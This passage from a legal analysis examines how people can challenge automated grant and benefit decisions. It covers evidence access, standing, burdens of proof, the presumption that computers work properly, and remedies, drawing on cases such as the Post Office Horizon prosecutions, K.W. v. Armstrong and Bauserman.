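The case is a poor guide to what one rejected applicant can achieve. The plaintiffs included three large scholarly associations and the Authors Guild, and were challenging a mass termination. Several of the individual scholars had grants of $60,000, and a lawsuit on this scale would make little sense for any of them alone. Unlike a rejected applicant, the scholars had already won their grants, which made it easier to show what they had lost.

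### A study of access to evidence

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025 to see whether people who obtain evidence about an automated system are more likely to succeed. The cases came from areas including employment, housing, policing, credit and benefits. Stewart coded access to evidence at three levels.

- Full access: the challengers obtained the inputs, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases.
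- Partial access: they obtained outputs or could infer patterns, but did not have the inputs or the logic.
- No access: the system stayed opaque throughout.

Among the 120 finished cases, challengers with full or partial access succeeded in 101 of 109 (93%), while those without access succeeded in one of 11 (9%). A case counted as a success if it ended in a judgment for the challengers, a court order, a regulator's finding against the defendant or a settlement of at least $50,000. Receiving a detailed explanation made no visible difference. Challengers with access did equally well with a detailed explanation or none, and four who had a detailed explanation but no access all lost.

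The study's list of 30 government-benefits cases shows the same pattern with even smaller numbers.

| Access to evidence | Cases | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | 14 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| None | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The only dispute that succeeded without access was over fraud controls at California's unemployment agency, which reversed mass lockouts after a public outcry and pressure from legislators. Several of the 30 cases were not about benefits, including two judgments about the British Post Office's accounting software, a dispute over school exam grades and another over visa applications. None of the cases concerned a competitive research grant.

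Stewart does not claim that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, so many people without evidence never reach court or enter the sample. Judges are also more likely to order disclosure when a case is strong, and then its strength explains both the access and the result. Government agencies and well-funded organisations nearly always obtain evidence, and may also win for other reasons.

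The way Stewart coded access adds to the problem. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims were general. People with better cases tend to make more specific claims, so the measure of access partly measures the strength of the case. Stewart coded everything alone, then recoded 50 cases two weeks later and got the same result for access in 47. This shows consistency, but a second person might have judged the cases differently. The totals also vary slightly between tables, and three losing cases that the text describes as having access appear in the appendix as having none. The no-access group has only 11 finished cases, so even these small differences can affect the results.

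The figures suggest that people rarely win these disputes on an explanation alone. They do not show how much obtaining the log would improve the chances of the applicant in case 417.

### Explanations and doubts about which model ran

People explaining a decision normally assume that the body used the system they are describing. If the fund's staff believe it used the declared rubric, they will explain that rubric. They might tell the applicant that feasibility was the weakest part of the proposal, which is true under both sets of weights.

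Numbers make an explanation more useful. Suppose the fund tells the applicant that 1.5 more points for feasibility would have brought the total to exactly 60. The total was 0.6 points short, so each feasibility point must have added 0.4 to it, which means a weight of 40% instead of the declared 20%. An explanation of the kind that the Court of Justice suggested in Dun and Bradstreet Austria could therefore expose the wrong rubric, if the fund calculated the explanation with the rubric it had actually used. Like recalculating the total, it would not expose a wrong model.

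Stewart proposes letting people test the system themselves. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a copy of the system and could submit up to 50 altered versions of their application. The organisation would have to use the version of the system that made the decision, and if it had not kept it, there would be a legal presumption in the person's favour. For fraud detection, a licensed representative would run the tests instead, so claimants could not learn how to avoid the controls.

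The proposal is mainly meant to show whether irrelevant details, such as a name or a graduation date, affect the result. The applicant in case 417 could use it more simply, by submitting the original application unchanged. This would be equivalent to the repeated runs an expert could do with the fund's files. But if the test system also contained the draft rubric, the scores would appear to confirm the decision. Because the organisation provides the test system, the applicant would still need evidence of which version of the rubric it contained.

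An applicant is likely to get more by requesting particular items from the assessment record than by asking for a general explanation. The applicant should ask for the three criterion scores, the text that the model received, the log entries for case 417 with the fingerprints of the model and rubric, and the dates on which anyone opened the file. The scores are the easiest to obtain under data protection law. If the fund refuses to release the fingerprints, the applicant may need a court order to get them.

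## Whether a suspicion is enough to bring a challenge

If the applicant in case 417 doesn't want to wait for the fund's files, they could start a challenge with only their score of 59.4, their rejection and a rumour about a draft rubric. Its success depends on whether the fund made a decision that a court or tribunal can review, whether the applicant is entitled to challenge it (known as standing), how much they must show at the start, and who has to prove what at the hearing. These questions are easy to confuse. An applicant can have standing and still lose at the start because a rumour is all they have.

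### Whether there is a decision to challenge

Courts usually review decisions, and a letter produced by software may not record one. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, a taxpayer who owed about A$1.16 million, including some A$335,000 in interest, had asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer typed a few details into a template for bulk letters and sent the result without reading it. According to the letter, the office would accept A$839,115.43, including interest. Pintarich borrowed money and paid on time. The tax office later maintained that it had never decided to cancel the rest.

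Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They accepted that the letter, read naturally, cleared the whole debt. But in their view a decision is made only when somebody reaches a conclusion and an outward act expresses it, and no official had reached a conclusion about the interest. The third judge thought that automation was making this idea of a decision obsolete, and would have considered how the letter looked to outsiders. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

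Under the majority's test in Pintarich, if an AI tool rejects a proposal that nobody has read, the funder has arguably not made a decision, because no official has reached a conclusion. The application would then still be pending, and the applicant could ask a court to order the funder to decide it. This might have helped the researchers whom CRANE rejected. But Pintarich is weak authority for protecting software from review. The dispute was about whether a favourable letter bound the tax office, the majority called the facts unusual, and they accepted that their test might not suit every issue.

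In *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), the Court of Appeal of New Zealand considered a man's conviction history compiled by the Ministry of Justice's software. Because of a fault, the software had replaced the dates of his convictions with the dates of his sentences. The High Court had held that producing the report was "essentially mechanical" and beyond judicial review. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the ministry runs the system and is responsible for its accuracy, but it left open how closely courts should examine such a process. *Automation under review* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Simpson Grierson, treats the ruling as a warning about AI-driven decisions too. That seems right in principle, although the software in this case only filled in dates and made no judgement about anyone.

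Zußner and Wang (2026), *Case 1*, compares how eleven legal systems would treat the same issue in an invented case. A restaurant owner applies online for a €5,000 pandemic bonus. The platform blocks her application and displays a message that she is ineligible, without giving a reason, and the responsible office says the block amounts to a formal refusal. The contributors agreed that using an algorithm does not in itself protect the refusal from review, but they identified different obstacles and advantages.

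| Legal system | What affects the owner's challenge |
|---|---|
| Germany | The message on the screen counts as a formal decision, because the office treats the matter as closed |
| Netherlands | In 2022 an Amsterdam court accepted a screenshot of a similar refusal as a decision |
| France | The refusal is void if it does not state that the authority used an algorithm |
| Italy | The court must be able to examine the whole automated process, including how the authority built it |
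| United States | The refusal is final, so a court can review it, but the owner may struggle to show an injury |

The French rule is unusually helpful to a claimant with few facts, who only has to point to what the letter omits. According to the German chapter, asking an office to explain a refusal does not count as an appeal, so an applicant who only asks for reasons could miss the deadline.

In case 417, the fund clearly made a decision. Officer B confirmed the rejection on 2 September and the fund sent a letter, which would satisfy even the majority in Pintarich. A benefit claimant whose risk score has only led to a referral for staff review is in a weaker position, because nobody has yet refused or stopped a payment. That claimant may have to wait for the outcome or challenge the use of the tool as a policy.

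### Standing to challenge a benefit decision or a grant rejection

Legislation usually sets the conditions for a benefit, and a person who meets them is entitled to the money. A claimant who disputes the agency's decision is therefore asserting a right of their own, and often has a statutory right of appeal. A grant applicant, by contrast, competes for a discretionary award and can lose to a better proposal even with an excellent one, so the applicant can claim at most a right to proper consideration.

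This difference matters most in US federal courts, where a claimant must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court could probably remedy. Even people claiming benefits can fail this test. Zußner and Wang describe a 2021 case in which a man said that a computer error had cost him a pandemic payment, and a federal court dismissed his claim for lack of an injury. The result is surprising because losing money is one of the most concrete kinds of injury, and Zußner and Wang suggest that it may reflect special features of tax law.

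Competitors for public money have a helpful precedent in Northeastern Florida Chapter of the Associated General Contractors v. Jacksonville (1993), in which building firms challenged a city programme that reserved some contracts for businesses owned by women and minorities. The Supreme Court held that the firms did not have to prove they would have won a contract, only that they were ready to bid and that the programme stopped them from competing on an equal footing. The applicant in case 417 could borrow this reasoning, but it does not fit perfectly. If the fund scored all 1,200 applications with the draft rubric, the applicants still competed on equal terms, even though the fund had announced different ones.

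The applicant might do better to claim a procedural injury. In Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife (1992), the Supreme Court accepted that a person with a legal right to a procedure that protects their concrete interests can enforce that right without proving that the correct procedure would have changed the result. The chance of a grant is a concrete interest. It is harder to show that the law gave the applicant a right to the declared rubric. A statute or binding regulation requiring the fund to use published criteria would help a great deal, but a call document alone may not create such a right.

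American grant disputes also raise the question of which court should hear them. In April 2025, in Department of Education v. California, the Supreme Court let the government stop paying disputed teacher-training grants while the litigation continued. The majority thought a claim for payment under a grant agreement probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government. That August, in a dispute over health research grants, the Court indicated that the challenge to the terminations probably belonged in the claims court, but the challenge to the guidance behind them could stay in a district court. Both orders were provisional and concerned people who already held grants. A rejected applicant has no agreement to enforce and would be seeking a fresh assessment, so a district court seems the natural place to sue, though neither order settles this.

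England has a more generous test. A person who seeks judicial review needs a "sufficient interest", and somebody whose own application failed will nearly always have one. It can be harder to show that the funder is subject to judicial review. A research council plainly is, but a network such as CRANE, which distributes a council's money through its own competition, could argue that it is not exercising a public function. The claimant must also act promptly, and in any event within three months. An applicant who received a decision on 11 September and waited for an internal review that ended on 11 December would have used up the whole period, although a court can extend it.

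Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets anyone challenge a decision that an EU institution has addressed to them. A researcher or company rejected by the European Commission is the addressee of that decision, so they do not have to show any further connection with it, but they normally have only two months to act. According to the EU chapter of Zußner and Wang's study, the Court of Justice is likely to accept a challenge to an automated refusal in the same way, though it has not yet ruled on the point. Applicants to national funds have to go to their national courts and meet whatever test of standing applies there.

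So the applicant in case 417 would probably have standing in England, or in the EU courts if the fund were an EU body. Standing is less certain in a US federal court, where a legal provision binding the fund to its published weights would matter more than any fact about the software.

### What an applicant has to show at the start

Benefit claimants usually face the lowest barrier to bringing a challenge. In Britain, a Universal Credit claimant who has asked the department to reconsider its decision can appeal to a tribunal without permission. The claimant must explain why the decision is wrong but need not know which model produced a risk score.

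Judicial review in England begins with a request for permission, which the judge will refuse unless the claim has a realistic prospect of success. In Sharma v Brown-Antoine (2006), the Privy Council, whose members are mostly UK Supreme Court judges, held that a claimant cannot get permission for a speculative case in the hope that later proceedings will strengthen it. This rule applies to an applicant who has only a rumour that an assessment departed from its declared procedure.

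American courts also require more than suspicion, under two separate rules. Under Ashcroft v. Iqbal (2009), a complaint must contain facts that make the alleged wrong plausible, and facts that are merely consistent with the allegation are not enough. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), lawyers, journalists and campaigners believed that the government was intercepting their calls with contacts abroad. They couldn't prove it because the surveillance was secret, and the Supreme Court held that a series of guesses did not give them standing to sue.

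Although these rules can seem circular to someone who needs the evidence in order to ask for it, suspicions about automated systems are sometimes wrong. Zußner and Wang describe a series of Estonian cases in which people contested tree-felling permits, partly on the ground that AI had unlawfully made the decisions. The forestry authority had not used AI, only other electronic tools that left its staff free to decide.

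Yorston, like an applicant with only a rumour, had little evidence for his suspicion. He alleged that officials had deliberately falsified his record, and that others had used against him a version listing 19 convictions, nine of which a court had quashed. He had no copy of that version, and the Court of Appeal said it could take the matter no further. It attributed the errors it could see to administrative mistakes. In July 2026, the Supreme Court of New Zealand refused permission for another appeal in *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), partly because he had little prospect of proving deliberate falsification. His claim still achieved something, because the ministry corrected the dates after he sued, but the courts found that this correction left them nothing to decide.

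A court would probably stop case 417 at this point if the applicant had only the total. The total could be due to chance, and the existence of a draft rubric does not show that anyone loaded it.

The three criterion scores would change that, because they show that the letter's total is wrong under the declared weights. They also support the specific suspicion, because only three of the 171 possible sets of weights turn those scores into 59.4, and the draft's is one of them. Another set, chosen at random, would give that total less than 2% of the time. The applicant should therefore ask for the scores before starting a claim, while making sure not to miss the deadline. A statement from a member of staff would also serve, as would a log entry showing that somebody loaded an unapproved file.

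### Presumptions in favour of officials and computers

At a full hearing, the person who alleges that an agency departed from its procedure normally has to prove it. In civil and administrative cases, this usually means showing that the departure more likely than not occurred. Two presumptions can make this harder to prove.

Under the presumption of regularity, a court assumes officials did their duty until somebody shows otherwise. Government would be unworkable if every agency had to prove each routine step in every case. US courts can apply the presumption strictly. In United States v. Chemical Foundation (1926), the Supreme Court required "clear evidence" to displace it. In National Archives v. Favish (2004), the Court held that a requester who sought official photographs and alleged official misconduct needed more than a bare suspicion to overcome the privacy of a dead man's family.

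The presumption can also help a citizen. In Pintarich, the taxpayer relied on it to argue that the officer must have been satisfied that the legal conditions for cancelling the interest were met. The majority found it unnecessary to decide the point.

A presumption that officials acted properly is poorly suited to an automated assessment, because the software can use the wrong file even when every official behaves properly. Officer B may have conscientiously checked the total against the pass mark, but that does not show that the fund had loaded the declared rubric.

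England has a separate presumption that a computer was working properly when it produced evidence. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors could rely on a statement in a computer document only if they showed that the computer had been operating properly and that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the statement inaccurate. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the presumption has applied since 2000, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). If the other side shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on the evidence must prove that the software was not faulty.

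The Post Office prosecutions show how much harm can result from presuming that a computer system works correctly. According to Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who ran local branches, of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the faulty Horizon accounting system. Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024. The presumption meant that prosecutors did not have to prove that Horizon worked, while the subpostmasters could not inspect the central system for faults. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* makes the general point that defendants without access to a system are unlikely to have the evidence they need to rebut the presumption. The presumption was not the only cause, as the Court of Appeal found in 2021 that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon.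 Defendants can do little to rebut the presumption if the other side withholds the evidence they need.

It is unclear how far the presumption that a computer worked properly extends to disputes about grants and benefits. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, described it as part of both civil and criminal law in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*. Mayer Brown writes that no presumption replaced the equivalent civil rule after Parliament repealed it in 1995. The presumption might not matter in case 417, because the computer correctly multiplied the scores by the weights it had and added them up. Presuming that it worked properly does not establish that someone gave it the right rubric.

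Reform has been slow and focused on criminal trials. The Ministry of Justice collected evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back section 69, and JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from a law reform charity, supported the change. In March she proposed a looser rule requiring a court to be reasonably satisfied that disputed computer evidence was reliable, but she withdrew it after discussions with the government. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, said he had the impression that the minister would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead, and asked whether the civil rules would follow.

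Procedural rules may not be able to change the presumption about computers, which is a common law rule. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) agreed in June that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The committee's next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October and left the parts on expert evidence and hearsay as they were. The presumption therefore appears to remain in force.

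### Shifting the burden to an agency without records

An agency that kept no usable record of an assessment may be unable to say which rubric it used. If the applicant still has to prove that the agency departed from its declared procedure, the agency wins by default. The argument for instead making the agency prove that it followed the procedure has four premises.

1. The agency knew, or could have known, which model and rubric it used, and the applicant could not.
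2. The agency could have kept a record at reasonable cost, and it knew that applicants might challenge its decisions.
3. If the applicant has to prove the departure regardless, an agency with no records is safer in court than one with good records.
4. Whoever is responsible for a gap in the evidence should bear the risk of what it conceals.

Once an applicant gives a specific reason for doubt, the agency should have to prove that it followed its declared procedure.

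Courts have accepted much of this reasoning elsewhere. In Kerr v Department for Social Development (2004), a man had claimed help with the cost of his brother's funeral, and his entitlement depended partly on the circumstances of siblings he had lost touch with. The department could have looked up their benefit records, which he could not do himself, but it failed to. The House of Lords held that it therefore could not use the missing information to defeat his claim. In Danfoss (1989), the EU's Court of Justice considered an employer whose pay system was so opaque that employees could not tell how it set individual wages. The court held that women who showed that they earned less than men on average did not have to identify the cause, and that the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate.

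The premise about cost is strong for a new grant scheme, which on Beshane's figures could store a whole round of records in seconds. It is weaker for an old benefits system that an agency would have to rebuild, and a court might reasonably give that agency time to adapt. Needing time does not by itself justify an indefinite exemption, particularly if the agency keeps using the system to stop people's payments.

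Missing records can also have an innocent explanation, which limits the premise about responsibility. The judges in Yorston discussed an earlier case in which a man complained that New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation had destroyed his file. The High Court accepted that destroying files after ten years was standard practice. An agency should answer for a missing record if it deleted the record during an appeal or never made one, but not if it deleted the record on schedule after the last appeal deadline.

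The most likely practical objection is that the rule would invite speculative claims. If 800 of the 1,200 applicants were unsuccessful, all 800 could allege, with almost no effort or expense, that the fund had used the wrong rubric. Requiring a specific reason for doubt would prevent most such claims. A draft US evidence rule on deepfakes, which Law360 reproduces, has a suitable structure. The challenger must first show that a jury could reasonably find that AI had fabricated or altered the item. If the challenger does so, the other side must prove that the item is more likely than not authentic. An applicant challenging an assessment might meet the first requirement by pointing to a total that does not match its components, or to a missing record that the fund had promised to keep.

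That threshold could still be too high for someone whose agency discloses nothing. In the March debate, recorded by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked the minister how a person could raise a computer error without proper access to the system behind it. The best answer is probably to count an unexplained refusal to produce basic records as a reason for doubt. An applicant who asked for the criterion scores and the rubric's fingerprint, and received neither, would then have more than a rumour to support a challenge.

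In criminal law, delay is the objection the government takes most seriously. The Ministry of Justice points out that computer evidence is common in high-volume cases such as driving offences, so a demanding rule could slow the courts. Lord Arbuthnot replied that France, Germany and India are all stricter about computer evidence and their criminal courts still function. The concern is weaker for a fund that keeps proper logs, because it could meet its burden in minutes by opening the commitment and producing the record. A fund without logs would face a long hearing, but it would be responsible for much of the delay.

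The penalty for a lost log could also be excessive. If losing a log automatically gave 800 people a grant, the fund's budget could not cover them, and other applicants would suffer for a clerical failure. The shift should therefore settle only whether the fund followed its procedure, and what the applicant receives should be a separate decision.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes creating the same incentive by rewarding good records instead of penalising missing ones. Under this proposal for US law, each agency would keep a dossier on the purpose, testing, monitoring and versions of every AI system it uses in its decisions. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly, and a significant change of model could require the agency to go through a formal process first. The two approaches are compatible, but courts should not extend this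 deference to an agency's claim that it used the audited system in a particular case.

Even under this more generous rule, the applicant in case 417 could not shift the burden of proof with only a total and a rumour. If they had the three criterion scores, they would hardly need the rule. It would make the most difference if they suspected a substituted model, which they could not detect from those scores. Suppose a supplier admitted changing its service at some point in July, and the fund had not recorded which version scored which application. The applicant would have no way to prove that the new version had scored case 417, but under this rule the fund would have to prove that it had not.

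## What an appeal body can decide when the procedure is in doubt

If the applicant in case 417 obtains the three criterion scores and the log entry, and the case reaches a hearing, the appeal body's powers depend largely on whether it conducts a merits review or a review of legality. In a merits review, it makes the decision again. In a review of legality, called judicial review when a court carries it out, it considers only whether the public body acted lawfully, and it usually sends an unlawful decision back to that body to be decided again.

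### Fresh decisions and reviews of legality

Australia relies heavily on merits review. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, explains that the Administrative Review Tribunal reconsiders the facts, the law and any discretion as if it were the original decision-maker. It normally applies lawful government policy unless the individual case provides strong reasons not to. British social security tribunals also decide entitlement afresh.

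A tribunal that can decide the facts itself often doesn't need to know which model ran. If an agency stops a claimant's benefit because software indicated that a partner had moved in, the tribunal can hear the claimant, read the tenancy agreement and decide whether there was a partner. That finding determines whether the claimant gets the money, even if the agency used the wrong version of the software.

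The procedure still matters to such a tribunal when the agency relies on the software's output as evidence, because the tribunal can't sensibly give weight to a risk score without knowing what produced it. It also matters when legislation defines the entitlement as whatever an approved tool calculates, because the tribunal then needs the tool, its version and its inputs to work out the right amount.

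Appeal bodies rarely replace a grant panel's judgement, so applicants can often contest only the procedure. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, lets rejected applicants request a review of how the evaluators handled a proposal, but not of its scientific merits. An applicant who argues that feasibility deserved 60 points instead of 44 will almost certainly lose, but an appeal body can check whether the fund weighted those 44 points at 40% instead of the declared 20% without judging the science.

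### The duty to follow announced rules

The applicant's proof is useful only if the law requires the fund to apply its declared rubric. In the United States, the main authority is Accardi v. Shaughnessy (1954). A man facing deportation alleged that the Attorney General had circulated a list of "unsavory characters" that included him before the Board of Immigration Appeals ruled on his case. Regulations required the board to use its own judgement. The Supreme Court held that he should get a new hearing if he could prove the allegation, even though he might lose again.

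The Accardi principle is strongest for regulations that an agency has formally adopted. In Schweiker v. Hansen (1981), the Court declined to hold the Social Security Administration to an internal manual that had no legal force. A rubric in a call document falls somewhere between a formal regulation and an internal manual. Federal grant rules help the applicant by requiring funding notices to describe the criteria and the review process.

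British courts enforce published policies more readily. In Lumba (2011), the Home Office's published policy favoured releasing foreign prisoners who had served their sentences and were awaiting deportation, but officials secretly applied a policy of detaining nearly all of them. The Supreme Court held that the detentions were unlawful. In Mandalia (2015), a student had sent bank statements covering too few days with his visa application. An internal instruction told officials to ask for missing statements before refusing an application, but the official did not ask. The Supreme Court held that the refusal was unlawful, even though the student had not known about the instruction.

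Mandalia particularly helps the applicant in case 417, who would not have to show that they had read or relied on the rubric. By the same reasoning, a rubric could bind the fund even if the fund kept it secret and published only a commitment to it. A public body may depart from its policy for a good reason, but loading the wrong file by mistake is not a good reason.

EU law reaches a similar result through equal treatment. In Lianakis (2008), a Greek municipality had listed three criteria for a planning contract without giving their weights. After the bids arrived, its committee set the weights at 60%, 20% and 20%. The Court of Justice held that the municipality could not use weights it had not disclosed to the bidders beforehand. That case concerned a public contract, but the EU's Financial Regulation also requires bodies awarding grants to announce their award criteria in the call for proposals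 and to treat applicants equally. An EU body that swapped its weights as the fund did in case 417 would find it very hard to defend the result.

Italian courts have gone furthest in applying these principles to software. In April 2019, the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, considered an algorithm that had assigned teachers to schools, sometimes far from their homes. It held that people must be able to know how such an algorithm works, and that a court must be able to review it fully, including how the authority built it and what data it used. The court confirmed this in further rulings that December.

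A later Italian case closely resembles case 417. Sforna (2023), in *Le garanzie di conoscibilità degli algoritmi*, describes a farmer near Salerno who had received payments for farming in the mountains in 2018 and 2019, under calls for applications that set out the algorithm. The payments agency then recalculated both years with what it called the "new algorithm" and concluded that it had overpaid him. It did not identify this algorithm or explain how it worked. In November 2022 the regional administrative court annulled both recalculations because the agency had given inadequate reasons and had denied the farmer a proper chance to respond. He had also complained that the agency had rewritten the rules of the calls after the event, but he won on the other two grounds and so never had to prove what the new algorithm did.

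### Seven steps for a board

A board that hears case 417 could proceed in this order.

1. Preserve the evidence. On the day the appeal arrives, the board orders the fund to suspend all deletion and to keep the log, the model, both rubrics, the full prompt and the extraction software. If a supplier holds any of these, the fund has to pass the order on.
2. Obtain the record. The fund hands over the log entry for case 417 and the three criterion scores, and opens its commitment to the declared rubric.
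3. Verify it. The board's staff check the rubric against the published commitment, 3fa0…, and the log entry against the root that the audit office holds. They also run the hardware checks if the fund has a signed bundle. The entry contains 9c41…, so the fund loaded a different rubric.
4. Bring in an expert if necessary. Recalculating a weighted total doesn't need one, but a suspected change of model does. A single expert for both sides costs less than two and should get a narrow question, such as whether the stored output fits the declared model.
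5. Decide whether there was a departure. The board finds that on 14 July the fund scored the application with the draft rubric. If the fund had no usable record, the result would depend on who bore the burden of proof.
6. Decide whether the departure mattered. Under the declared weights the total is 64.3, which is above the pass mark of 60.
7. Choose a remedy.

The board should record its answer to step 5 before starting step 6. Otherwise the fund can argue that the applicant would have failed anyway, and the board may never establish which rubric the fund used. That finding matters to the other 1,199 applicants even if it doesn't change this applicant's result.

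### Secret scoring rules at a hearing

Step 2 is harder if the fund says its rubric must stay secret. A judge could read it in a closed session without the applicant, but the UK Supreme Court held in Al Rawi (2011) that courts cannot ordinarily do this in a civil trial unless Parliament has authorised it. A confidentiality ring is more realistic. The applicant's lawyer and expert read the rubric and promise not to share it, though this does not help an applicant who has no lawyer.

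Idaho is a well-documented example of secrecy at benefit hearings. The state pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities, and software sets each person's annual budget. In July 2011 the state changed the software's variables, weights and starting amount, according to the case-law site Midpage (2015). Many people's budgets fell, and the notices gave only the new figure. The ACLU of Idaho, which represented those affected, reports that the state called its formula a trade secret until a court ordered the state to disclose it.

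*K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho's judgment on the tool itself, explains how the tool worked. An assessor visited each person and filled in a form about needs such as feeding and mobility. The software then added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one woman, it started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then made other adjustments.

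Some of the answers came from a copyrighted scoring booklet of about 20 pages. Assessors copied scores from it by hand onto worksheets, and a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state let people look at parts of the booklet but not copy the questions or answers, and its hearing officers refused to make the state produce the booklet at appeals. The publisher feared that disclosure would reduce sales and allow coaching for the test. The court held that these restrictions violated due process because nobody could prove a scoring error without the document that contained it. It suggested a protective order and access to only the pages needed, usually the scoring pages and worksheets.

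A grant board could adopt the same approach. In case 417, it would give the applicant the weights and the three scores, but show the exact wording of the prompt only to an expert under a duty of confidence.

The court also looked at how the state had built the tool, which the hearing officers had no power to correct. The state started with 3,512 records of past participants and used 733, after discarding others with errors or missing data. One record showed a budget of $24 million. State officials estimated that the tool gave too little to between 10% and 15% of the programme's participants, who numbered about 3,600. The officials knew the tool needed recalibrating every year but hadn't done it.

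The court held that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily. Proof that the state had run the declared tool correctly would not have answered that finding. The court ordered the state to plan improvements and regular testing, write standards for appeals and make sure that everyone who appealed had a suitable representative. An earlier injunction had already restored budgets to their level before July 2011. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page, the court approved a settlement in 2016, but the state had still not introduced a fair replacement, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work.

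### Whether the departure made a difference

Courts don't normally overturn a decision for an error that changed nothing. They differ in how sure they need to be.

| Court | When an error counts |
|---|---|
| England | The court must refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome would not have been substantially different, unless there is an exceptional public interest |
| US federal courts | The challenger normally has to show that the error caused harm (Shinseki v. Sanders, 2009) |
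| EU courts | The court annuls the decision if the outcome might have been different without the error |
| Australia | There must be a realistic possibility that the decision could have been different (LPDT, 2024) |

England's test is in section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981, which Parliament added in 2015.

A re-run gives a court better evidence on this point than it usually has. A human panel can't forget an application and judge it again, but an expert can have the automated system score it a hundred times with the declared rubric. In the earlier example, those runs averaged 64.3 with a standard deviation of 2. If they follow a bell curve, about 98% of them pass, and the applicant should succeed under all four tests. An applicant who scored 50 on every criterion would total 50 under either set of weights, and should lose under all four tests unless a re-run produced different criterion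 scores.

The tests can lead to different results for an applicant whose runs under the declared rubric average 57, with about 7% reaching 60. An English court could well conclude that rejection was highly likely anyway and refuse a remedy. In an EU or Australian court, the applicant could argue that a 7% chance is realistic. None of these courts has expressed its test as a percentage, and judges may be reluctant to do so.

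The effect of a skipped human step is much harder to estimate. If the fund had promised that a reviewer would read every proposal and nobody did, running the model again would not show what a reviewer would have thought. The fund would probably struggle to satisfy section 31(2A), and a court that guessed at the reviewer's opinion would be judging the merits itself.

A court can also find that a public body departed from its declared procedure and award almost nothing for it. In Lumba, the Supreme Court held that the Home Office had unlawfully imprisoned two men but awarded them only £1 each, because the Home Office could and would have detained them lawfully under its published policy.

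### Remedies for one applicant and for everyone

A merits tribunal can replace the original decision with its own. The English High Court can do so only when it is reviewing another court or tribunal, so it would quash the fund's rejection and send the application back to the fund.

Scoring the application again with the declared rubric, and a seed chosen by the declared rule, is more reliable than having the fund recalculate the total, because the draft rubric in the prompt may also have influenced the three scores. The board should say in advance that the new result will stand. Otherwise, either side could ask for another run.

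The other applicants complicate this. At least one of them passed only because the fund used the draft weights. That person did nothing wrong, may already have hired staff, and isn't a party to the appeal. CRANE promised to reassess everybody, but a fund that has signed grant agreements cannot easily withdraw them. In that case, a sensible compromise is to rescore everybody, fund those who now qualify, and leave existing awards in place.

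A person who wins only on procedural grounds can end up being assessed by the same algorithm again. Arkansas provides home attendant care to people with severe physical disabilities. Nurses set the weekly hours at their discretion until January 2016, when the state introduced an algorithm that placed people in tiers with fixed hours. The people who sued said it had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The case-law site Midpage (2017) lists the consequences, including going without food and staying in soiled clothing.

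Seven people sued in January 2017, and a judge quickly stopped the state from reducing their hours under the new system. The state's Supreme Court upheld that order in November. The court ruled that they did not have to exhaust the agency's appeals first, because they faced harm that money could not repair.

The main evidence was the public notice of the rule change, so the judges did not need to see inside the algorithm. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' own chronology, *Court Ordered Information*, records that in May 2018 the trial judge found the notice defective because it had not explained the nature and significance of the new assessment method. The judge barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. The order affected about 8,000 people, according to the Associated Press (2018).

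The nurses did not get their old role back. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reported that the federal Medicaid agency had told the state it would not approve a method based on professional discretion. The state adopted an emergency rule and kept using the algorithm. The trial judge held the state in contempt, but in April 2019 the Supreme Court overturned that finding 5–2 because the emergency rule complied with the order, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The temporary order that protected people's hours probably helped them more than the final ruling on the notice did.

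Money is the natural remedy when an agency has already taken it from people. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify fraud, and the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes what happened to one claimant, Grant Bauserman. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and declared its earlier decisions void. It later returned the money.

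Bauserman sued for himself and others in the same position. The claimants said that the agency's questionnaires did not explain why it suspected them, and that many people never received the questionnaires because the agency sent them only to online accounts. The court held that people could claim damages from the state for a breach of Michigan's constitutional guarantee of due process. To decide this, it assumed that the allegations were true, and it made no findings about how MiDAS worked.

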